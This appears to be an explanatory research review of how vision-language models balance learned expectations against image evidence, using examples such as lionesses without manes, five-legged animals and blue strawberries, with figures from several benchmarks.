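The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image if the lion has a mane, divided by its probability if the lion has none. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 that a lion has a mane, and the image is five times as probable if the lion has none. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 by the likelihood ratio of 1/5 gives posterior odds of 1.8, which is a probability of 1.8 / 2.8, or 0.64. The model still predicts a mane, although the image is evidence against one.

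| Prior probability of a mane | Image favors "no mane" by | Posterior odds | Posterior probability of a mane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 to 1 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 5 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 5 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 50 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The prior of 0.6 is roughly what people in Ryu and colleagues' study gave for the next lion they might encounter. The other numbers are made up.

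If a model's prior probability that a lion has a mane is 0.9, the image has to favor "no mane" by more than nine to one to change the answer. A sharp photograph of a lioness's head should do that easily, because a lion with a mane would hardly ever look like that. So if the model gets such a photograph wrong, it must also have extracted too little from the image or given it too little weight.

Models do seem to combine information in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models 2,765 questions, each with a text passage and a picture that supported different answers. In one example, the passage described an overcast gray sky and the photograph showed a blue one. The researchers blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to weaken the evidence by varying amounts.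 They measured how strongly each model preferred one answer with neither source, with only the passage and with only the picture, and used these measurements to predict its preference with both:

$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here *s* is the logarithm of the posterior odds, π₀ is the logarithm of the prior odds, and *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> are the evidence from the text and the image. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so this is Bayes' rule with an extra weight β for each source, which allows for a model relying too much on one of them. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule in which the model follows the more decisive source did clearly worse.

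When Barua and colleagues also estimated the weight of the prior from the data, it was close to 1, the value Bayes' rule requires, in three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 in the fourth. But they did not vary the prior independently of the evidence, so their study doesn't test what happens when a model has an especially strong expectation.

### Sixteen hundred exceptions

Frank and Allaway's VISaGE dataset contains 1,601 photographs of exceptions and the same number of photographs of typical examples. They started from lists of features that people associate with familiar things, and kept the categories that also appear in THINGS, a collection of typical photographs of objects. They then used GPT-3.5 to generate exceptions to each generic, and found photographs of them through an image search.

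The two researchers then checked the material by hand, removing invented exceptions, such as a "strawberry blonde cheetah", and wrong pictures, such as photographs of the actor Ryan Gosling under "gosling". They also added exceptions of their own. The result covers 171 categories, 296 pairs of a category and an attribute (such as cats and long tails) and 437 exceptional subcategories (such as lionesses and three-legged cats).

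The photographs leave out exceptions that are rare or hard to photograph. For example, an owl with insomnia is an exception to "owls sleep in the day", but it looks like any other owl. The typical and exceptional photographs also come from different sources, so they may differ in ways unrelated to manes or tails.

Frank and Allaway studied how models trade off two priors. The semantic prior is the expectation that a generic such as "lions have manes" holds for members of the kind. The pragmatic prior is the expectation that the picture and the text belong together and are both relevant. A model shown a picture of a lioness has to let the picture override the semantic prior to answer "Does this lion have a mane?" correctly. If the question is "Do lions have manes?", it has to ignore the picture, against the pragmatic prior.

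The reported scores are for eleven open models with about 2 to 12 billion weights. Each prompt began with "Answer yes or no", and only the first token of the answer counted. The table uses lions to illustrate the seven conditions, but the scores are for the whole dataset.

| Photograph | Question | Right answer | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male lion | Do lions have manes? | Yes | 82% | 64–93% |
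| Lioness | Do lions have manes? | Yes | 39% | 16–68% |
| Lioness | Do lionesses have manes? | No | 73% | 51–82% |
| Male lion | Do lionesses have manes? | No | 60% | 33–81% |
| Male lion | Does this lion have a mane? | Yes | 79% | 58–91% |
| Lioness | Does this lion have a mane? | No | 71% | 53–84% |
| Lioness | Does this lioness have a mane? | No | 74% | 59–86% |

### Questions about the kind

"Do lions have manes?" has the same answer whatever picture accompanies it. Yet all eleven models did worse, by between 26 and 51 percentage points, when the photograph showed an exception instead of a typical example. Ten of them answered "no" more often than "yes".

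The effect was smaller for questions about the subcategory, such as "Do lionesses have manes?" Nine models did worse when the photograph showed a typical member of the larger category, while both versions of Gemma 3 did slightly better. Frank and Allaway suggest that models may attend more to atypical pictures than to typical ones, which would make a lioness more distracting than a male lion.

The models apparently answered questions about lions in general as if they were at least partly about the lion in the photograph. On questions about the kind, replacing a typical photograph with an exceptional one reduced the share of yes answers by 43 points, from 82% to 39%. On questions about the individual, the share fell by 50 points, from 79% to 29%. A model that answered both types of question correctly would show no drop on the first and a 100-point drop on the second.

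*Visual distraction* also occurs with pictures that have nothing to do with the question. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 13 models were less accurate, by a median of 5.0 points, when given a picture from a different question than when given no picture. This drop is far smaller than 43 points, probably because a random picture rarely supports a particular wrong answer the way a picture of a lioness supports "no".

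Perhaps the VISaGE prompts should have told the models to ignore the picture, but the models might still have used it. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly instructed models either to consider only the image or to ignore it. Without extra training on the task, the models followed these instructions unreliably. When told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and give the color of a watermelon's rind, one model answered "red". The same model made the opposite mistake when told to consider only the image and say how many legs a horse has. It gave the usual answer, four, although the picture showed something else.

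### Questions about the individual

The results for individuals are mixed. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions like "Does this lion have a mane?" The last column shows the results when the question named the exception, as in "Does this lioness have a mane?"

| Model | Typical photograph | Exceptional photograph | Exceptional photograph, exception named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.9% | 53.3% | 59.0% |
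| Phi-3.5-Vision | 84.6% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| SmolVLM2 | 85.1% | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| InternVL3 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Idefics3 | 85.7% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.3% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.5% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 71.2% | 77.1% | 83.1% |
| Molmo | 71.9% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 68.3% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 57.8% | 78.8% | 76.6% |

Seven models did worse on exceptional photographs, by 11 to 38 points, as we would expect if the word "lion" led them to predict a mane. But the other four did better on exceptions, by 6 to 21 points.

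Naming the exception helped only a little, even though "lioness", unlike "lion", doesn't suggest a mane. In the seven models that did worse on exceptions, accuracy had fallen by about 20 points on average, and naming the exception recovered about 3 of those points. Frank and Allaway offer two possible reasons. Models may have learned less about the subcategories because their names are rarer. Many of those names also contain the name of the category, as "tripod cat" does, so models may still associate them with the category's usual features.

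The researchers conclude that violating the pragmatic prior had a stronger effect than violating the semantic one. With exceptional photographs, ten of the eleven models were more accurate about the individual than about the kind, while the reverse was true of LLaVA-NeXT. So the picture of a lioness interfered more with the models' answers about lions in general than "lions have manes" interfered with their answers about the lioness.

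### How much the picture contributes

The scores show only which answers the models gave, so Frank and Allaway used Shapley values to estimate how much the picture and the words contributed to each of SmolVLM2's answers. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the picture and the pieces of text. The method removes them in every combination and averages how much each one changes the probability of the model's answer.

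Suppose, for simplicity, that the question counts as one piece. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 with neither question nor picture, 0.90 with the question alone, 0.20 with the picture alone and 0.60 with both. Adding the picture lowers the probability by 0.30 with or without the question, so its Shapley value is −0.30. Adding the question raises the probability by 0.40 with or without the picture, so its Shapley value is 0.40. Ignoring the signs, the picture accounts for 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, of the total contribution.

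In SmolVLM2, the picture's share was larger for questions about the individual than for questions about the kind, as it should be, but only by 0.3 standard deviations for typical photographs and 0.19 for exceptional ones. The difference between exceptional and typical photographs was bigger, with the picture's share about 0.6 standard deviations higher for exceptional ones on both types of question.

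Frank and Allaway take this to suggest that models use visual information to counteract what the text leads them to expect. But the limits of the probability scale could also explain the result. If the question alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, a picture of a male lion can add at most 0.10, while a picture of a lioness can subtract up to 0.90. The picture's share could then be larger for exceptions even if the model processed every picture in the same way. The analysis also covers only one model, the smallest of the eleven.

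### A tendency to say yes

When a VISaGE question refers to an individual by its category name, the right answer is always yes for typical photographs and no for exceptional ones. A model that tends to answer yes to any question would therefore do well on typical photographs and badly on exceptional ones, even if it had no expectations about lions.

The scores alone can't rule this out. If *A*<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy on typical photographs and *A*<sub>e</sub> the accuracy on exceptional ones, a model answers yes to a share *A*<sub>t</sub> of the former and 1 − *A*<sub>e</sub> of the latter. There are equally many of each, so its overall share of yes answers is

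$$Y = \frac{A_t + (1 - A_e)}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A_t - A_e = 2\left(Y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every answer is yes or no, the drop in accuracy is exactly twice the amount by which yes answers exceed 50%. LLaVA-NeXT answered yes 68.8% of the time, an excess of 18.8 points, and its accuracy dropped by twice that. Because the drop follows arithmetically from the excess of yes answers, it can't explain why the model answered yes too often.

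A general tendency to say yes is well documented. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* that LLaVA-1.5, the predecessor of LLaVA-NeXT, answered yes to between 86% and 95% of the questions in four tests where yes was right for about half or slightly fewer. In a fifth test, with many questions about recognizing things like landmarks and artworks, it said yes slightly too rarely. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to yes when a rough impression of the picture isn't enough to answer the question.

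*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Seventeen leaned toward yes, and the tendency grew as the pairs became harder to tell apart. If exceptions are harder to judge than typical animals, models could also lean toward yes when asked whether a lioness has a mane.

But some models favor "no." *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to answer "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The four models that did better on exceptions in VISaGE also answered "no" more than half the time.

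Frank and Allaway speculate that these four models took the question as a hint, since someone who asks whether this particular lion has a mane may have a reason to doubt it. The models' answers about the kind suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they tend to answer no. When the photograph showed a typical member and the question was "Do lions have manes?", the same four models had the four lowest scores because they again answered no too often. That question doesn't hint that anything is unusual about a particular lion.

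### Separating the explanations

Rayeed and colleagues separate a model's ability to tell two cases apart from its leaning toward one answer, using two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of yes answers when yes is right, and *F* is the share of yes answers when no is right. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes the two cases better, and a negative *c* means it is biased toward answering yes.

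By these measures, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL2 were almost equally good at distinguishing typical photographs from exceptions in VISaGE. For LLaVA-NeXT, *H* is 0.909 and *F* is 0.467, which gives a *d′* of 1.42 and a *c* of −0.63. For DeepSeek-VL2, *d′* is 1.48 and *c* is 0.26. LLaVA-NeXT lost 38 points on exceptions and DeepSeek-VL2 gained 16, mostly because they leaned toward different answers.

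We still can't tell from a negative *c* whether a model leans toward yes because it expects manes or because it has a habit of answering yes. In the odds calculation, a prior of 0.9 multiplies the odds of a mane by nine for both the male lion and the lioness. A model with no expectation about manes, but with a habit that multiplied the odds of yes by nine, would give the same results, including 0.64 for the lioness.

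Some of the other conditions help to narrow down the explanation:

- **"Do lions have manes?" with a lioness.** The picture and noun are the same as in "Does this lion have a mane?", but the right answer is yes. A model that said yes regardless would get the question about the kind right and the one about the individual wrong. Only LLaVA-NeXT came close to this pattern, with yes answers to 68% and 47% of the two questions. The other models mostly answered no to both, so they can't have been saying yes indiscriminately. A weaker tendency remains possible.
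- **"Does this lioness have a mane?" with a lioness.** Compared with "Does this lion have a mane?", only the noun changes, and the right answer is no both times. A fixed tendency to say yes would affect both questions equally. The 3 points that seven models recovered are therefore the best evidence in VISaGE that the word "lion" itself contributed to the mistake. They may understate its effect, since "lioness" contains "lion".

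The objection that models tend to answer yes doesn't apply to the finding about irrelevant pictures. The question "Do lions have manes?" and its right answer are the same for both photographs, so a fixed bias toward yes or no can't explain the 43-point drop. The evidence for the pragmatic prior is therefore stronger than the evidence for the semantic prior, and the comparison between the sizes of the two priors is less reliable than it looks.

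As a control, researchers could show the same lioness and ask whether "this lion" has antlers. If a model's output was "yes" much more often for manes than for antlers, a general bias toward "yes" couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could also ask "Is this lion maneless?", for which the correct answer would be yes.

Another solution is to avoid yes/no questions. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pairs of generated pictures, each pairing a normal picture with a counterfactual one, meaning a picture made to show something familiar in an unusual form. Its yes/no questions had the same weakness as VISaGE's. For example, the correct answer to "Is the foam light and airy and not dense and heavy?" is yes for the normal picture and no for the altered one.

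The multiple-choice version asked for the density of the foam and offered four options. One was right for the altered picture, one was the canonical answer (right for typical foam), and two were wrong for both. A model's tendency to say yes doesn't affect the results in this format. If a model chose randomly among the three wrong options, a third of its mistakes would be the canonical answer, so a much higher share would indicate that it was relying on what is usual.

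Chen and colleagues report that even strong models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave the canonical answer when the picture contradicted it. Tests that ask a model to count parts also avoid the yes-answer problem, because the answer is a number.

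## Dogs with five legs: counting parts that differ from the usual number

Counting questions, like the multiple-choice questions in CDH-Bench, let researchers distinguish canonical answers from other mistakes. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs has given the canonical answer, while one that says six has only miscounted.

### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this type in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, using a benchmark called VLMBias. They asked an image generator for side views of well-known animals and then had it add one leg to each. They discarded the unclear pictures, which left 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. The questions, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", did not name the animal or suggest a number.

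The benchmark has six other kinds of picture:

- car and shoe logos with altered parts, such as a fourth Adidas stripe
- national flags with one star or stripe too many or too few
- chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards with one piece missing or replaced
- game boards with an extra or missing row or column
- optical illusions, some of them redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong
- grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern

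The researchers first showed five models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) 66 unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. The table gives their average results on the benchmark itself. The last column is the bias rate, the share of answers that were canonical.

| Kind of picture | Correct | Canonical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
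| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The average of 17.05% slightly overstates how well the models counted. It includes yes/no questions about illusions, which a model can get half right by guessing, and half of the illusions were unaltered. Without the illusion questions, the average falls to about 11%.

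The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count.

Unlike the rest, the patterned grids were invented by Vo and colleagues, so no model could have learned what belongs in a particular cell. The canonical answer is the number that the surrounding cells suggest, and the models gave it 43% of the time. So a picture can create a misleading expectation without any knowledge about kinds.

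People can make the same mistake if they get only a glimpse. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number about a third of the time. At 2 seconds, they were right 94% of the time.

### Backgrounds, names and longer reasoning

To find out what triggered the canonical answers, Vo and colleagues removed everything but the relevant object from the photographs and redrew the diagrams without their familiar surroundings. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%.

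They conclude that the background leads models to the canonical answer. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to about 27%. Nearly half of the canonical answers that disappeared were replaced by other wrong answers, which suggests the models also had trouble counting.

Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a shoe, lowered accuracy in all five models, by 4.5 points on average and by more than 6 in o3 and o4-mini. Vo and colleagues take this as confirmation that knowledge learned from text influences the counts. The name may also have made the subject easier to recognize, which would strengthen an expectation whether or not it was learned from text.

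Instructions helped very little. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7.

In reasoning models such as o3, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell, while the usual number kept getting rarer as an answer. The longest reasoning therefore tended to end in some other wrong number. This doesn't prove that too much reasoning causes mistakes, because the length of the reasoning wasn't fixed in advance and the models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

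The models often produced little reasoning, and o3 produced none for 36% of the questions. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them for only 30% of the questions. It got 52% right when it used the tools and 25% right overall, though the questions it used them for may have been easier.

GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, scored 31% on the benchmark. Most of its improvement came from the chess pieces, where it scored 85%. It scored 5% on the animals.

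### Rabbits with four ears

Some of the VLMBias questions would be hard even without a misleading expectation. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that can't count 20 lines accurately might sensibly fall back on the usual number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) reduces this problem by keeping most of the counts small.

The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects and checked every pair by eye. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited copy in which one part has an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. In the main test, a model chose among four numbers: the correct count, the usual count and two others.

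People counted correctly in 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. These figures come from majority votes of 25 people who had all passed a counting test, so a typical individual would probably score somewhat lower. Still, the high scores show that the parts in the altered pictures were clear enough to count.

With reasoning switched off, sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the canonical answer to 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong answer to 11.4%, so 77% of the errors were canonical, compared with the 33% expected by chance. About 74% of their errors were still canonical when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the list of options didn't cause the pattern.

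A model could do well on normal pictures and much worse on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, a model with publicly available weights, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

In most model families, the larger versions gave fewer canonical answers. Vo and colleagues had found the reverse in two older families. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the bias rate was 53% for the 7-billion-weight version and 68% for the 72-billion-weight version. A bigger model has probably learned the usual numbers more thoroughly, but it may also be better at using the picture, and either effect could be stronger.

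Models gave the canonical answer for 73% of the altered insects and other bugs, but for only 9% of the altered buildings. Prevalence may explain part of this difference, since nearly every ant has six legs, while many cottages have more than one chimney. Bugs' legs are also thin and numerous, which makes them harder to count.

### Missing parts

The models did much worse when the researchers had removed parts than when they had added them. They answered with the usual number in 64–67% of cases when parts were missing, such as a dog with three legs, and in 22–36% of cases when there were extra parts, such as a cat with three tails.

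This CounterCount result is the most relevant to the lioness, because she also lacks something that people associate with lions. VLMBias couldn't have shown the difference, because all its altered animals had an extra leg.

Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook, and that models then fill the gap from prior knowledge. Another reason may be that in ordinary photographs a part that isn't visible usually still exists. Suppose one in ten photographs of four-legged dogs shows only three legs because the fourth is hidden, and one dog in a thousand really has three. Among photographs that show three legs, four-legged dogs then outnumber three-legged ones by about 100 to 1, so "four" is a good answer for most of them.

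Extra parts have no such everyday explanation, because a dog with four legs almost never appears to have five. By the same odds calculation as for the lioness, seeing a fifth leg is strong evidence against the usual number, while not seeing a fourth is only weak evidence.

That would make the models' mistakes more understandable, but not correct. The researchers had checked that the edited area was in full view, and a mane is much harder to hide than a leg. People also rarely had trouble with the altered pictures.

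The wording of the question could also contribute when the picture shows none of the parts to be counted. "How many red cheeks does this Pikachu have?" suggests that there are some.

### Five attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five ways to get models to rely more on the picture. The table shows, in percentage points, how each one changed the results on altered pictures in the multiple-choice test.

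| Change | Models | Correct answers | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Direct attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

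In the first test, questions about "this parrot" became questions about "this animal". Because this made almost no difference, Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the expectation doesn't come from language alone and must come from the visual side. The result does show that the name in the question isn't what triggers the canonical answer. But a model that recognizes a parrot in the picture can still use what it has read about parrots, so the test doesn't show where the model learned the usual number. (Other experiments address that question more directly.)

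The blurring was meant to make the subject harder to recognize while keeping the parts easy to count. It can't hide the subject completely, because a sharp picture of a bird's legs still shows that they belong to a bird. That may be why blurring had a much smaller effect than removing the backgrounds did in VLMBias, although the two studies also used different models and pictures.

The warning to count only what they saw raised the models' average to 53.8%. This was still far below the score for people, who got 97.8% with the warning and practically the same without it.

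The attention test went inside the models. When a model computes its answer, its attention weights determine how much each piece of the picture contributes. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in Gemma 3 4B they received 20% more. To test whether attention affects the answer, Alzahrani and colleagues increased it artificially in some of the model's attention heads, the units that compute these weights. A head's weight for a piece of the picture is proportional to *e*<sup>*z*</sup>, where *z* is a score that the head computes. They replaced the score with

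$$z' = z + \log \alpha$$

for the pieces that showed the relevant parts, which multiplies their weight by α before the head rescales all its weights to add up to 1. If a dog's legs receive 10% of a head's attention and α is 3, their new share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. In some versions, the researchers also blocked the rest of the picture.

All 14 models improved although the picture contained no new information, so they must have been making too little use of information they already had. But the gain was small, even though the researchers had marked the relevant parts by hand and chosen the best of twelve settings for each model. More attention to those parts evidently isn't enough to fix most of the mistakes.

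### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on VLMBias. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 128 VLMBias questions to test a method for model self-improvement. The model searches for changes to its instructions or its view of the picture that help it answer, then builds the useful ones into its weights. The table gives the scores before and after.

| Model | Original model | After self-improvement |
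|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 45.1% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 17% from 2025, because the 128 questions may contain a different mix of pictures. But the improvement is too large to come from sampling alone. Neither Claude Haiku 5.5 nor GPT-6 Luna is its company's strongest model, so the best current models may score higher.

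The ranking also depends on the test. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better than Qwen3.8-27B on CounterCount (64.6% and 62.1%) but 29 points worse on Zhang and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that CounterCount tested the models with reasoning switched off, while Zhang and colleagues left it on.

*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tests for this type of counting mistake among others, with 2,480 questions in 20 groups. One group of 163 questions uses pictures that contradict what language would lead a model to expect, and another group of 250 asks about things that aren't in the picture. More than 20 models did markedly worse as the tasks moved from simple counting to logical combinations and difficult conditions, such as crowded scenes, aerial photographs and partly hidden objects. Misleading expectations are therefore only one of several reasons why models miscount.

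### A wolf in 84 pieces

The models may answer "four" because they don't see the fifth leg, not because they expect four legs. One picture that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail supports this explanation. It shows a wolf with five legs, and Qwen3.8-27B answered "four" in all ten attempts, once describing the picture as "a normal walking dog/canine".

The model had divided this picture into 84 tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. After a change made it divide pictures more finely, it used 2,124 tokens, 910 of them for the legs. It then answered "five" in all five attempts, and in one it added that the picture might be manipulated.

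Qwen3.8-27B built two changes into itself, the finer view and a counting procedure with the instruction to trust direct observation over the typical number. The table shows how often the model was right about four of the pictures with each change.

| Picture | Original model | Finer view only | Procedure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
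| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |

With a finer view of the Audi logo (84 tokens instead of 21), the model still named the brand and counted four rings. It began to give the correct answer, "five", only when it had the counting procedure. With both changes, its one mistake was to answer "six".

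Zhang and colleagues chose these examples from questions on which the two changes had helped, so the examples don't indicate how common each problem is, but they do show that current commercial models have the same difficulties. Four such models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, answered "two" in all 21 of their attempts at the bird question. For the wolf, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its attempts, and the other models always answered "four".

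### Poor sight or a strong prior

To test whether the models failed because the pictures lacked detail, Vo and colleagues showed each picture at three sizes. Average accuracy was 15.4% when the longer side was 384 pixels, 17.4% at 768 pixels and 18.3% at 1,152 pixels. They concluded that the failures came from memorized knowledge instead.

More detail can decide the answer for some pictures and still make little difference on average. Enlarging the wolf picture, for example, produced the right answer in four of five attempts without any change to the model. But the finer view alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the 128 questions by only 3.7 points, about as much as the larger pictures had helped the 2025 models.

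Two further results from VLMBias suggest that the necessary information was often available to the model. A simple classifier trained on the output of the image encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. At the last layer of the language model, a classifier could still separate the two groups 89% of the time. The pictures of five-legged animals had been edited, however, so the classifiers may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs.

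Moondream, one of the models trained to count by pointing, has only 2 billion weights. It gives the position of every leg it finds, and the researchers took the number of positions as its answer. It counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals, compared with 2% for the five much larger models. The legs were therefore clear enough for a small model with suitable training to count.

A model that can detect a leg may still miscount legs. In another test, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Most of its answers were some other wrong number. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

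The expectation therefore hid a second weakness in o4-mini. When the model stopped giving the usual number, it could not reliably count the parts instead. This is also a likely reason why removing the backgrounds produced so many new mistakes.

Poor sight and a strong prior can therefore both contribute to the same error. A coarse view of a wolf provides only weak evidence about the number of legs, so the model relies on its prior, and its wrong answer is nearly always "four". Without the prior, its wrong answers would vary more. With the Audi logo, the model followed its prior even when the view was finer.

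Qwen3.8-27B's scores fit this account. On the 128 questions, the finer view alone added 3.7 points and the counting procedure alone added 6.3, but the two together added 16.4. Neither helps much alone, because the model must both make out the parts and count them.

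## Blue strawberries: whether the expected answer comes from text, and what changes it

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged wolf has must have learned that wolves have four legs. Most vision-language models start out as language models, so it could have learned this from text before it received any pictures. It could also have learned it from thousands of photographs of four-legged animals, or from both.

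The two sources are hard to separate because a picture can lead a model to use knowledge it learned from text, as happened when Xu and colleagues' models recognized a photographed sparrow as a bird.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the expectation comes from text | If it comes from images |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without a picture | The answer predicts the model's mistakes with pictures | The answer predicts them poorly |
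| Change the wording and keep the picture | The mistakes change | Little changes |
| Trace the answer inside the model | The path runs through the word for the object | The path runs from the look of the object to the answer |
| Train the model further on text alone | The mistakes become rarer | Little changes |

None of these tests is decisive, and a model that learned from both sources would give mixed results.

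Text can teach a model a lot about how things look. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes how language models develop priors about the visual world from text alone. Adding images may leave such knowledge mostly intact. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with versions also trained on images. The extra training helped the models use what they knew about categories but didn't substantially change that knowledge. But reporting bias is a reason to expect images to matter too, since writers often leave out typical features that photographs show.

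### What color is this strawberry?

How often a model answers from expectation instead of the picture depends a lot on the feature. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested color and size. They took photographs of 575 objects with a well-known color and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading, which produced realistic images such as a blue strawberry. They asked LLaVA-NeXT for each object's color and chose the new one from the five common colors it rated least likely. For size, they made 877 pictures that reversed the usual relative size of two objects, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

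They then asked three models, each with about 7 billion weights, two types of question. The right answer was blue for "What color is this strawberry?" and still red for "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows how often each model answered the color questions correctly.

| Model | "This", normal picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", normal picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
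| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Unusual colors lowered accuracy on questions about "this" strawberry by at most 4 points, and the typical mistake was to confuse similar colors such as gold and orange. Unusual sizes lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The models did much worse on questions about "most" strawberries, where they often gave the color in the picture. Frank and Allaway found the same thing when they asked about lions in general and showed a lioness.

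This is very different from the five-legged animals, whose legs the models in Vo and colleagues' study almost never counted correctly. The evidence in the picture is the more likely explanation. Blue covers the whole strawberry, while a fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture and the model has to count to notice it. The strength of the expectation is unlikely to explain the difference, because people are probably about as sure that strawberries are red as that dogs have four legs.

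The form of the question may also matter. LLaVA-NeXT tended to answer yes in VISaGE, but that tendency can't affect its answer to "What color is this strawberry?", which isn't a yes-or-no question.

### Where the answer changes inside the model

Golovanevsky and colleagues also followed the answer from layer to layer. Normally, only the last layer's hidden state goes through the final step that turns it into word probabilities. In a technique called early decoding, researchers apply that step to earlier layers as well:

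$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\sigma(h_l))$$

Here *h*<sub>l</sub> is the hidden state at layer *l*, σ rescales it, *W*<sub>U</sub> converts it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

When LLaVA-NeXT was shown a blue strawberry and asked about "most" strawberries, the probability of "red" typically rose in the middle-to-late layers, and "blue" overtook it near the end. When the question was about "this" strawberry, "blue" was well ahead by the middle layers, though "red" still rose slightly in later layers.

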